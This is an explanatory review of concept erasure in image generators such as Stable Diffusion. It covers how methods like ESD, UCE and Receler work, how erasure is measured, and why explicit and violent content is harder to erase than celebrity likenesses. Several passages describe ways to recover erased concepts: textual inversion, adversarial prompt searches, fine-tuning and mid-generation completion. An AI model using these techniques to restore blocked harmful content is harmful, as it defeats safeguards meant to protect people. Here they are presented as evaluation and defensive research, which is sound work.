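# Why some concepts are harder to erase from generative models than others

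## How image generators hold concepts and how erasure changes them

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces one chosen concept, called the target concept, such as a particular actor's face, a painter's style or nudity. The practice grew out of how image generators learn. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model on which researchers have done most of this work, learned from more than two billion captioned pictures scraped from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's makers kept pictures that the dataset's curators had flagged as inappropriate. Retraining on a cleaner collection is possible but takes a lot of computing time. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had explicit images filtered out of its data, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*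 (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Most erasure methods need a couple of hours on one GPU, and the quickest needs less than a minute.

Erasure works much better on some concepts than on others. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven methods on the same model. All seven nearly stopped it from drawing the chosen celebrities, but none was comparably effective against sexual and violent content. Knowing how these models make pictures and which part of the process each method alters helps show where such a gap could come from.

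### What developers try to erase

Moon and colleagues sort image targets into five rough groups, while noting that the field has no standard definition of a "concept":

- identities, meaning the likeness of a real person, usually a celebrity
- artistic styles, from Van Gogh's to those of living illustrators
- copyrighted characters and other intellectual property, such as Mickey Mouse or Pikachu
- objects, such as churches, golf balls or horses
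- explicit or violent content, which papers usually label NSFW ("not safe for work")

Hardly anyone needs a generator that cannot draw objects such as cars, and Moon and colleagues left objects out of their benchmark for roughly that reason. Researchers still test erasure on objects, partly because an off-the-shelf image classifier can check the result.

Erasure can also target dangerous knowledge in language models, such as how to build a weapon, and is then usually called unlearning. A language model writes its answer one word-piece at a time rather than building a picture, so unlearning means changing the model until it can no longer supply certain facts or procedures. The knowledge may also be stored differently. Earlier work traced facts to the middle layers of a language model, whereas Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative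 Models*, found visual concepts scattered across the network that draws the image.

### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, a program adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and a neural network predicts that noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a little of it, and repeats, often for 50 or 100 steps.

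Denoising full-size images is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran the whole process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion works this way. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation through a series of layers and then enlarges it again.

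The prompt reaches the U-Net in two stages. A text encoder (in early Stable Diffusion, a model called CLIP) turns each word or word-piece into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then mix those embeddings into the picture. Every location in the half-finished image produces a "query", and every word-piece produces a "key" and a "value". Where a query matches a key, the corresponding value flows into that location:

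$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is a scaling constant. The keys and values come from multiplying the word embedding $c$ by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Several erasure methods discussed below change only these matrices.

A model that only did this would follow its prompt rather loosely. The standard fix is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the program now and then swaps the caption for an empty one, so a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt, $\epsilon(c)$, and without one, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$. At generation time the model makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

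$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution. If one of the thousands of numbers in a noise prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh", then with $\alpha = 7.5$, a common setting, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, which pushes the picture strongly toward Van Gogh.

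### Where a concept sits

If a single layer stored "Van Gogh style", erasing it would be simple. Basu and colleagues looked for such a layer in Stable Diffusion. They scrambled the embedding of the key word in a caption, so that the picture no longer reflected that word. Then they copied in the activations of one layer at a time from an undamaged run and checked whether the picture matched the caption again.

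In the U-Net, divided into 70 layers, different sets of layers restored style, objects, colour and action, and no single location restored all four. The first self-attention layer, where parts of the image exchange information without any text input, restored style but not objects, colour or action. Cross-attention layers mostly had little effect, except for action in the middle of the network.

In the text encoder, by contrast, a single spot restored all four kinds of attribute. This was the first self-attention layer at the last word-piece of the subject's name. However, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) repeats the tracing on later models and finds the same scatter in the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but no single spot in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. Such a spot seems to appear only in generators whose only text encoder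 is a single CLIP model.

A developer has roughly two options. One is to remove the concept where the model processes its name, which is precise and takes little compute but leaves intact the parts of the model that draw it. The other is to change those parts, which also draw many other concepts.

### Fine-tuning with negative guidance: ESD

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method from Gandikota and colleagues' paper, and most later work compares itself with it. It turns guidance around. To erase Van Gogh's style the developer supplies the words "Van Gogh" and no pictures at all. There are two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training, and each training step goes like this:

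1. The copy in training starts drawing from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, leaving a half-denoised image.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt "Van Gogh" and once with no prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into a target.
4. It nudges the weights of the copy in training so that its own prediction for "Van Gogh" moves toward that target.

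The target is

$$\epsilon(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

with both predictions taken from the frozen copy. The first term, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$, is what the original model would do with no instructions, and it serves as the neutral starting point. The bracket is the same one as in guidance, the part that the words "Van Gogh" add. When the ESD team amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it into an image, they could see the patterns of the concept in it. The minus sign reverses the push, and $\eta$ sets how hard the reversed push is. In the example above, with $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

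After 1,000 such steps, the model's prediction for "Van Gogh" is on the opposite side of the no-prompt prediction from where it started. Ordinary guidance then strengthens the erasure. If the no-prompt prediction has stayed at 0.2, the guided value is now 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, down from 2.45.

The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. The aim is a model that produces an image $x$ with probability

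$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model. The more confidently the original model would label an image "Van Gogh", the rarer that image should become. Nothing in the expression protects other concepts, and pictures that merely resemble Van Gogh's get pushed down as well. A larger $\eta$ makes this worse. When the team erased nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$ the figures were 92% and 34%.

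The effect of erasure also depends heavily on which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights. When it erases "Van Gogh", his style disappears from images whose prompts contain his name, and other painters' styles stay nearly intact. ESD-u changes everything in the U-Net except cross-attention, and it also removes elements of Van Gogh's style from images in the style of many other artists. This wider effect is a defect when erasing a style, but developers want it when erasing nudity, because a model can draw nudity when the prompt never mentions it. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore uses ESD-u for nudity, and also for objects.

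Together with the tracing results, this suggests that ESD-x mostly breaks the link between a name and a style. ESD-x never changes the self-attention layer that restored style in Basu and colleagues' experiment. The model may well still be able to produce Van Gogh's style. The prompt "Van Gogh" no longer triggers it, but something else might.

### Editing the weights in one step: UCE

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ directly, without training, so that the target's name produces the keys and values of a harmless replacement (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*). The replacement is the word "art" for an artist's name and the empty prompt for nudity.

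The developer draws up a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

In the first sum, $c_i$ is the embedding of "Van Gogh" and $v_i^*$ is the output that the old matrix gave for "art", so the sum is small when the new matrix treats the painter's name as if it read "art". The second sum is small when every concept on the preserve list gives the same output as before. Because both sums are squared errors of a linear map, as in linear regression, the best $W$ has an exact formula:

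$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The edit takes under a minute to compute. UCE erased 100 artists at once with only a small loss in how well images matched their captions, but erasing 500 severely degraded the model.

A linear map has to send similar inputs to similar outputs, so the objective should be hard to satisfy when the embedding of a preserved concept is nearly the same as the target's. Reducing one of the two sums then increases the other, and the formula gives a compromise between them.

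Another weakness of UCE is that it identifies the target only by the embedding of its name. A prompt that describes the target without naming it (an indirect prompt) has other embeddings, which the edit may miss. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, give the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* argues that closed-form methods generally share this weakness because they represent the target by a few short prompts that name it, and that paraphrases consistently get around the edit.

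### Adding a small module: Receler

Huang and colleagues built Receler to deal with paraphrases. They leave the original weights unchanged and insert a small "eraser" network after each cross-attention layer, adding 0.37% to the U-Net's parameters. Each eraser adds a correction to its layer's output. The training target is the same as ESD's, with two additions.

One technique limits the correction to the regions of the image that respond to the target's name. Cross-attention maps identify these regions, and training penalises any correction outside them. If the target is a car parked by a lake, the lake should come out unchanged.

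The other is adversarial training. The program searches for an artificial prompt, a string of numbers that need not correspond to real words, that makes the erased model draw the target again. It then trains the erasers against that prompt and repeats both steps. Training against many such prompts is meant to help the erasers block ordinary indirect prompts too.

Comparisons often include several other methods. Concept Ablation (AC) fine-tunes the model to draw a broader concept when a prompt contains the target's name, such as any cat for "grumpy cat". MACE combines edits to cross-attention with small add-on modules and uses masks to find the target in the image. Selective Amnesia (SA) borrows from research on how networks forget old tasks. It is very slow, and one run took Moon and colleagues more than 476 GPU-hours.

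### Stepping in during generation: SLD and sparse autoencoders

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and act only while it generates an image. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third noise prediction to the usual two, which are $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ and the prediction for the user's prompt. The third is for a text that describes unwanted content. Schramowski and colleagues used a list of twenty terms that included violence, nudity and theft, but the text could equally be "Van Gogh". Each step then moves toward the prompt and away from the unwanted text. The correction applies only to the numbers in the prediction where the prompt pushes the image toward the unwanted content, and it can start after the first few steps to preserve the overall composition.

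Sparse autoencoders offer a finer tool. They are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally each feature stands for something a person would recognise. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one on the output of a cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion. To find the features for a target, they compared each feature's average activation on images with and without the target. During generation, whenever a selected feature is more active than its average, the method multiplies it by a negative number and passes the result to the next block. They needed one block for styles and another for objects, which fits the scatter that Basu and colleagues found.

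The features seem more useful for locating a concept than for removing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tried to use them to remove horses from images. Weak multipliers left the horse in, and strong ones pushed the activations outside the model's normal range and ruined the picture. They got cleaner results by using the features only to locate the horse, then overwriting the patches that contained it with activations from elsewhere in the same image.

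Anyone who has the model's files can switch off a method of this sort, which is why Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) call such methods external in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. They instead train a similar network to replace a layer that the text must pass through to reach the image model, so deleting the network would leave the model without a layer it needs.

### Most tests use old models

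Nearly all of the published evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, 2022 models that today's generators have long surpassed. ESD's main experiments used 1.4, and Moon and colleagues used 1.5. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (April 2026) still describes 1.4 as the most widely used model in earlier erasure studies.

Newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have replaced the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image together as one sequence, a shift that *EraseAnything++* (2026) traces. *GEM* (2026) points out that these models lack the cross-attention keys and values that UCE rewrites. For its experiments, *GEM* had to apply ESD and UCE to other weights, and it left out Receler because the available version did not work on either model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*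 (2026) avoids the problem by editing only the CLIP text encoder, which FLUX still uses alongside a second encoder.

Differences between erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may therefore be weak evidence about current systems. Differences in how hard concepts are to erase are more likely to carry over, at least when they come from the concept itself, such as how many ways there are to describe it. But Kumar and colleagues, who test newer models, concentrate on styles and objects, so most of the data on identities and explicit content still comes from older models.

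## What it means for a concept to be hard to erase

Researchers call a concept hard to erase for at least four reasons. After erasure, the model may still generate the concept when a prompt names it, or when a prompt describes it without naming it. Erasing the concept may damage neighbouring concepts. Or the concept may disappear but take very little effort to restore. The same concept can look easy to erase by one of these criteria and hard by another.

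### Four measures

The simplest test uses direct prompts, which name the target. A researcher generates images from the same prompts before and after erasure and counts how many contain the target. The residual rate is

$$r = \frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}}$$

*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering six categories of concept, reports the share removed, $1 - n_{\text{after}}/n_{\text{before}}$. Residual rates can differ a lot within a single category. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), ESD reduced the share of images showing the target from 98.67% to 59.33% for "automobile" (a residual rate of 0.60) and from 92.67% to 10% for "bird" (0.11).

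Indirect leakage is the same ratio on indirect prompts, such as "a jockey clearing a fence" for a horse:

$$\ell = \frac{n^{\text{ind}}_{\text{after}}}{n^{\text{ind}}_{\text{before}}}$$

The result depends on who writes the descriptions and how. For *EMMA* (2025), ChatGPT wrote short descriptions of each target and expanded them into longer ones, and people then evaluated the prompts.

Collateral damage is the average loss across $k$ neighbour concepts, where $a_j$ is the share of images that correctly show neighbour $j$ when a prompt asks for it:

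$$d = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{a_j^{\text{after}}}{a_j^{\text{before}}}$$

Moon and colleagues choose neighbours automatically, taking the 100 WordNet words that CLIP places closest to the target. Some are not obvious, such as "banana" for Pikachu. When they erased Pikachu with ESD, the share of banana prompts that produced a banana fell from 0.8 to 0.2, a damage of 0.75. With UCE it fell only to 0.6. These figures are rough because they drew only ten images per word. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly reports that erasing "red car" harmed "red bus". Erasing a concept can also damage the rest of a prompt that names it. Ren and colleagues show a picture of Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake, and one method that erased Iron Man also removed the fireworks.

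Recoverability is about effort, which could mean training steps, example pictures or attempts at finding a prompt. One way to write it is as the smallest effort $s$ that brings back half of the original rate:

$$s^* = \min\{\, s : n_s / n_{\text{before}} \geq 0.5 \,\}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of target images after effort $s$, and a low $s^*$ means high recoverability. The threshold of one half is arbitrary. Most experiments instead fix the effort and report the recovery rate, $n_s/n_{\text{before}}$. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), for example, tests erased models before and after three common kinds of fine-tuning.

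Suppose a developer erases two concepts with the same method and generates 100 images for each test. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Horse | A singer's face |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, before → after | 95 → 2 | 90 → 18 |
| Residual rate | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Indirect prompts, before → after | 80 → 48 | 20 → 2 |
| Indirect leakage | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Neighbour (a donkey; another singer), before → after | 90 → 36 | 90 → 81 |
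| Collateral damage | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Direct prompts after 50 steps of further training | 76 | 27 |
| Recovery rate | 0.80 | 0.30 |

On direct prompts the horse looks ten times easier to erase than the singer. On everything else it looks much harder.

### Blocking the route or removing the concept

The invented horse disappears from pictures made with direct prompts but comes back easily, which would make sense if the model could still draw horses. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. A coherent picture with no horse in it is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to draw one.

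One proposal distinguishes two ways an edit might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit changes where the prompt steers the picture. The model can still draw the target, and another input may produce it. In "destruction-based removal", the edit lowers the probability of the target itself. The prompt still steers toward the target, but the model produces something nearby that it can still draw.

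To see which account fits which method, they tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects (including churches, golf balls and springer spaniels) and three painters' styles. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u work as described above. The other four were:

- gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 pictures of the target
- task vectors, which train a copy of the model to draw the target more readily and then shift the original weights the opposite way
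- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and then trains against them
- RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that still produce the target

Lu and colleagues then tried to recover each target from the erased model. Textual inversion optimises an artificial word until the erased model generates the target from it. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt. In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. The noise test adds extra noise at every step to move the image off its usual denoising path.

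The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target concept. The last column gives the same percentage for the 12 other concepts, which was about 78% for the unedited model.

| Method | Direct prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion from step 10 | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
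| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to erase the target almost perfectly when tested with direct prompts. But textual inversion brings the target back in 71% of images after UCE and in under 1% after gradient ascent. UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account, while gradient ascent fits the destruction account. The methods that resist recovery best also do the most harm to other concepts.

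The images that replace the target support the same conclusion. As the edit gets stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tend to produce one consistent replacement, while ESD produces varied images, as if the prompt no longer guided the model toward anything specific.

It seems better to treat avoidance and destruction as two ends of a scale, since several methods fall between them. STEREO holds up well against both searches for a prompt, but the target appears in 21% of images when the original model runs the first ten steps of generation. Task vectors resist textual inversion, yet a model edited this way still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was blank.

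Some of these probes are also weaker evidence than others. In the fill-in test, the classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of images for every method. But the blank square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier was given the whole picture, so it may mostly have recognised the part that the erased model left unchanged. The completion test has a milder form of this problem. The noise test kept the best of 24 attempts per prompt, as scored by CLIP, so it shows that the target can appear but not how often it would. Still, switching to an ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step was enough to produce the target in 13% to 20% of images after UCE or ESD.

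Nearly all these figures are averages over the 13 concepts, so the experiment is much more useful for comparing methods than for comparing concepts. There are hints of differences between concepts. Extra noise brought back churches in cases where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed. Gradient ascent ran for only 10 steps on springer spaniels and garbage trucks, against 60 for everything else. The study also leaves out abstract targets such as violence. The table shows that recoverability depends heavily on the method, so a comparison between two concepts means little unless the method and the probe stay the same.

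### Comparing with a model that never learned the target

There is a stricter standard for erasure than failing to draw the target. An erased model should behave like a model that someone trained from scratch without the target's data. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, measure the distance between the two with a score called FADE:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

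Here $p_r$ is the model that never saw the target, $p_u$ is the erased model and $c$ is the prompt. Each model generates samples, and the score compares how probable those samples are under both models. A score of zero means the two models behave identically. Exact probabilities require too much computation for a diffusion model, so Cho and colleagues estimate them from how well each network predicts the noise in an image.

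Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images in 50 artistic styles and then erased the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. For comparison, they trained models on the same collection without those three styles. After erasure with ESD, a classifier no longer recognised Van Gogh's style in any of the images, which is complete success by the usual test. But the model's distance from the comparison model, measured by FADE, rose from 108 before erasure to 209 after it. Two comparison models trained with different random seeds differed by only 1.9.

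When prompted for Van Gogh, the comparison models drew in a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. The ESD model's pictures had no particular style, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that trains the model away from the prompt's contribution. Because of this lack of style, an outsider could work out which painter the developer had erased.

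Whether concepts seem to differ at all can depend on the measure. Another method, SalUn, stopped the classifier from recognising Picasso in 89% of images, Monet in 74% and Van Gogh in only 26%. By this measure Van Gogh is by far the hardest of the three to erase, but their FADE scores were nearly the same, at 213, 215 and 217.

The same thing happens with text. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove facts about invented authors from a language model. The standard score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, where 0 is a perfect match with a model never trained on the facts. Yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. Other unlearned models repeated a single word endlessly or declined to answer, whereas models never trained on the facts gave plausible guesses, such as that an author's father was a dermatologist.

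This standard matters a lot when the aim is to remove the influence of someone's data. It hardly matters when the aim is to stop a model from drawing nudity, because the replacement need not match what a model never trained on nudity would have drawn. The image experiment also has a likely weakness. If its comparison models started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the set-up suggests, their original training already included Van Gogh's work.

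### When a concept only looks hard

All four measures rely on counting images that contain something, usually with an automatic detector. If the detector misses half of all true targets both before and after erasure, the misses cancel out in the residual rate, but false alarms do not. For example, a detector might find 90% of true targets and wrongly flag 10% of other images. If 90 of 100 images show the target before erasure and none do afterwards, the detector flags 82 images before and 10 after, so the residual rate appears to be 0.12 when it is really zero.

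Detector error rates vary widely between concepts. To detect styles and cartoon characters, Moon and colleagues use a model that reads images and text. In their checks, it wrongly flagged 8% of other pictures as impressionist but only 0.3% as ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style. If it still finds impressionism in 8% of images after erasure, all of those detections could be errors. For celebrities, they use a dedicated face detector with a reported accuracy of 98%, so part of any gap between celebrities and styles could come from the difference in detectors.

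Nudity is especially hard to detect reliably. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, found that NudeNet, the usual detector, missed 43% to 50% of nude images but was right about 99% of the time when it flagged one. *VisualErase* (2026), by contrast, reports false positives. In one test of an erased model, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, and a stricter check found recognisable nudity in none of them. NudeNet had flagged censor-like blurs, male torsos, armour and puppets. Both findings can be true because Liu and colleagues used photographs and pictures from an unedited model, whereas erased models produce strange textures that trigger false positives. Liu and colleagues also counted bare male chests as nudity, which *VisualErase* does not.

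The choice of check affects how well erasure appears to work. On direct prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of the unedited model's images and 24.6% after UCE, a residual rate of 0.26. With the stricter check, the figures were 35.6% and zero. The stricter check may undercount nudity, since it missed 4 of 19 nude images in a calibration set. It also counts a blur as success, which favors the method proposed in *VisualErase* because that method sometimes produces one. Nudity rates from different papers are not comparable, partly because the papers set NudeNet's confidence threshold differently: 0.45 in *VisualErase*, 0.6 in *Erased but Recoverable* and 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026).

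Measured erasure also depends on the prompts. Many studies of explicit content use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts released with Safe Latent Diffusion. Moon and colleagues note that only 2.8% of the resulting images had a NudeNet score above 50%, so a low count after erasure doesn't by itself show that the method worked. Dividing by the count before erasure fixes this but makes the result far more sensitive to false positives. If 3 of 100 images show the target and the detector wrongly flags another 5, perfect erasure lowers the count from 8 to 5, which gives an apparent residual rate of 0.63 even though the concept is gone.

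Ren and colleagues account for weak prompts by measuring each prompt's effectiveness, the share of its images that show the target before any erasure. They then keep a subset of prompts that are at least 80% effective. Scores on that subset and on the full set correlated at about 0.98 across erasure methods, so weak prompts probably do not change which method looks best. They could still distort a comparison between concepts such as nudity and celebrities, because celebrities' names nearly always produce the target. Prompts from earlier attacks can introduce a different bias. One popular set of 151 came from an attack aimed at ESD and SLD, according to *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024). Using it may well make those two methods look worse than their rivals.

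Styles often have no yes-or-no count. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and score styles by the CLIP similarity between the image and the style's name. They rescale the scores so that the lowest in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose erasure lowers a style's similarity from 30 to 24. If scores in the comparison range from 20 to 30, the rescaled score falls from 1 to 0.4. If they range from 24 to 30, it falls to 0, and the same edit appears to have erased the style completely.

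Similarity scores are a poor guide to whether the target is present. Liu and colleagues found that the scores of images with and without the target overlapped heavily, for both nudity and Van Gogh's style. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with direct prompts, similarity scores and classifier results gave opposite rankings of gradient ascent and UCE. The classifier recognised the target less often after gradient ascent (0.6%, against 4.4% after UCE), but the average similarity to the target was higher (24.3 against 22.4).

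## How results differ between identities, styles, objects and explicit content

Moon and colleagues tested the same seven methods on 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten fictional characters, ten painters and three kinds of NSFW content (nudity, violence and "disturbing" images). Ren and colleagues also included objects. In both studies, named people and characters were the easiest to erase on average, and violent or explicit content was the hardest. But the size of the gap depends a lot on the prompts and the detector, and studies differ on whether styles or objects are harder to erase.

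### Names against explicit and violent content

Moon and colleagues used a language model to write about 10,000 prompts for each target, adding details such as clothing or setting. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the target, with the residual rate in brackets.

| | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.638 | 0.647 |
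| SLD | 0.012 (0.02) | 0.349 (0.51) | 0.213 (0.33) | 0.339 (0.52) |
| AC | 0.022 (0.04) | 0.330 (0.48) | 0.413 (0.65) | 0.438 (0.68) |
| ESD | 0.085 (0.14) | 0.047 (0.07) | 0.098 (0.15) | 0.343 (0.53) |
| UCE | 0.001 (0.00) | 0.034 (0.05) | 0.363 (0.57) | 0.603 (0.93) |
| SA | 0.002 (0.00) | 0.163 (0.24) | 0.199 (0.31) | 0.327 (0.51) |
| Receler | 0.008 (0.01) | 0.026 (0.04) | 0.038 (0.06) | 0.272 (0.42) |
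| MACE | 0.002 (0.00) | 0.050 (0.07) | 0.196 (0.31) | 0.344 (0.53) |
| Mean residual rate | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

NSFW content has the highest residual rate with all seven methods, although the margin is tiny with SLD and AC. Celebrities have the lowest rate with every method except ESD, which removes characters more completely. The gap is widest with UCE, which removes celebrities almost completely but leaves NSFW content nearly untouched. Receler, the best method on NSFW content, still leaves 42% of it.

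Two features of the set-up probably exaggerate the gap. Each celebrity, character and painter was erased in a separate model, whereas nudity, violence and disturbing images were all erased from a single model. Also, the celebrity prompts contain the celebrity's name, but a typical violence prompt describes a city under bombardment without using the word "violence". So the celebrity column mostly measures residual rates on direct prompts, while the NSFW column is closer to indirect leakage. This difference in prompts is partly realistic, since people who want violent pictures would also describe a scene.

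Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish "general" concepts (harm and nudity), which may concern any user, from "specific" ones such as a face or a character, in which one person or company has a stake. Their harm category includes violence, suicide, hate and harassment. They tested ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five randomly chosen targets for each specific category. Six of the methods have not yet been introduced. Negative prompting (NEG) and SEGA act during generation, SDD and Forget-Me-Not (FMN) fine-tune the model, SPM trains small adapters, and EMCID rewrites weights by formula. The residual rates below are calculated from the paper's detection rates and exclude styles, which have only a similarity score.

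| | Celebrities | Characters | Objects | Nudity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| MACE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| SLD | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| SDD | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| NEG | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| SPM | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FMN | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
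| EMCID | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SEGA | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

On average, names are again the easiest to erase and harm the hardest, with objects in between. Some methods break this pattern. SEGA is the best of the ten at removing harm but barely works on names, and SDD removes nudity more thoroughly than celebrities. By contrast, SPM and FMN remove most images of characters but have almost no effect on nudity or harm.

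Among the ten methods, those with higher detection rates for celebrities also tend to have higher rates for characters (a correlation of 0.94), and the same holds less strongly for harm and nudity (0.65). Ren and colleagues take this as a reason to treat general and specific concepts as separate problems. That seems sensible, but ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. For example, leaving out SEGA, which fails on both celebrities and characters, lowers the 0.94 to about 0.73.

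Weak prompts can't explain the high figures for harm and nudity, because both columns use only the subset of reliable prompts. The choice of prompts made little difference to ESD anyway. It left 64% of harmful images on the full set of prompts and 67% on the reliable ones, and for nudity the figures were 18% and 16%. (The paper labels these percentages as the share removed, but they fit its own detection rates only as the share remaining.)

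### How much of the gap comes from the detector

Moon and colleagues judged every NSFW image, even for nudity, with Q16, a classifier that flags inappropriate images of any sort. On the I2P prompts, Q16 flagged 37.2% of images, about 13 times as many as the nudity detector NudeNet did. A picture with no nudity can therefore count as a failed erasure of nudity if it is gruesome or merely unsettling.

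UCE's results on nudity suggest that the choice of detector could have a large effect. In one study, the share of images that Q16 flagged barely changed, from 0.515 to 0.514. Ren and colleagues used NudeNet, and the share fell from 0.81 to 0.11. The two studies also used different prompts and had UCE erase different things, so the detector may explain only part of the difference.

A rough calculation gives a sense of what is at stake. Suppose Receler erased NSFW content perfectly, so that the 27.2% of images Q16 still flagged were all false alarms, and suppose clean images from the other models set off Q16 equally often. Correcting for those false alarms gives ESD a residual rate of

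$$\frac{0.343-0.272}{0.647-0.272} \approx 0.19$$

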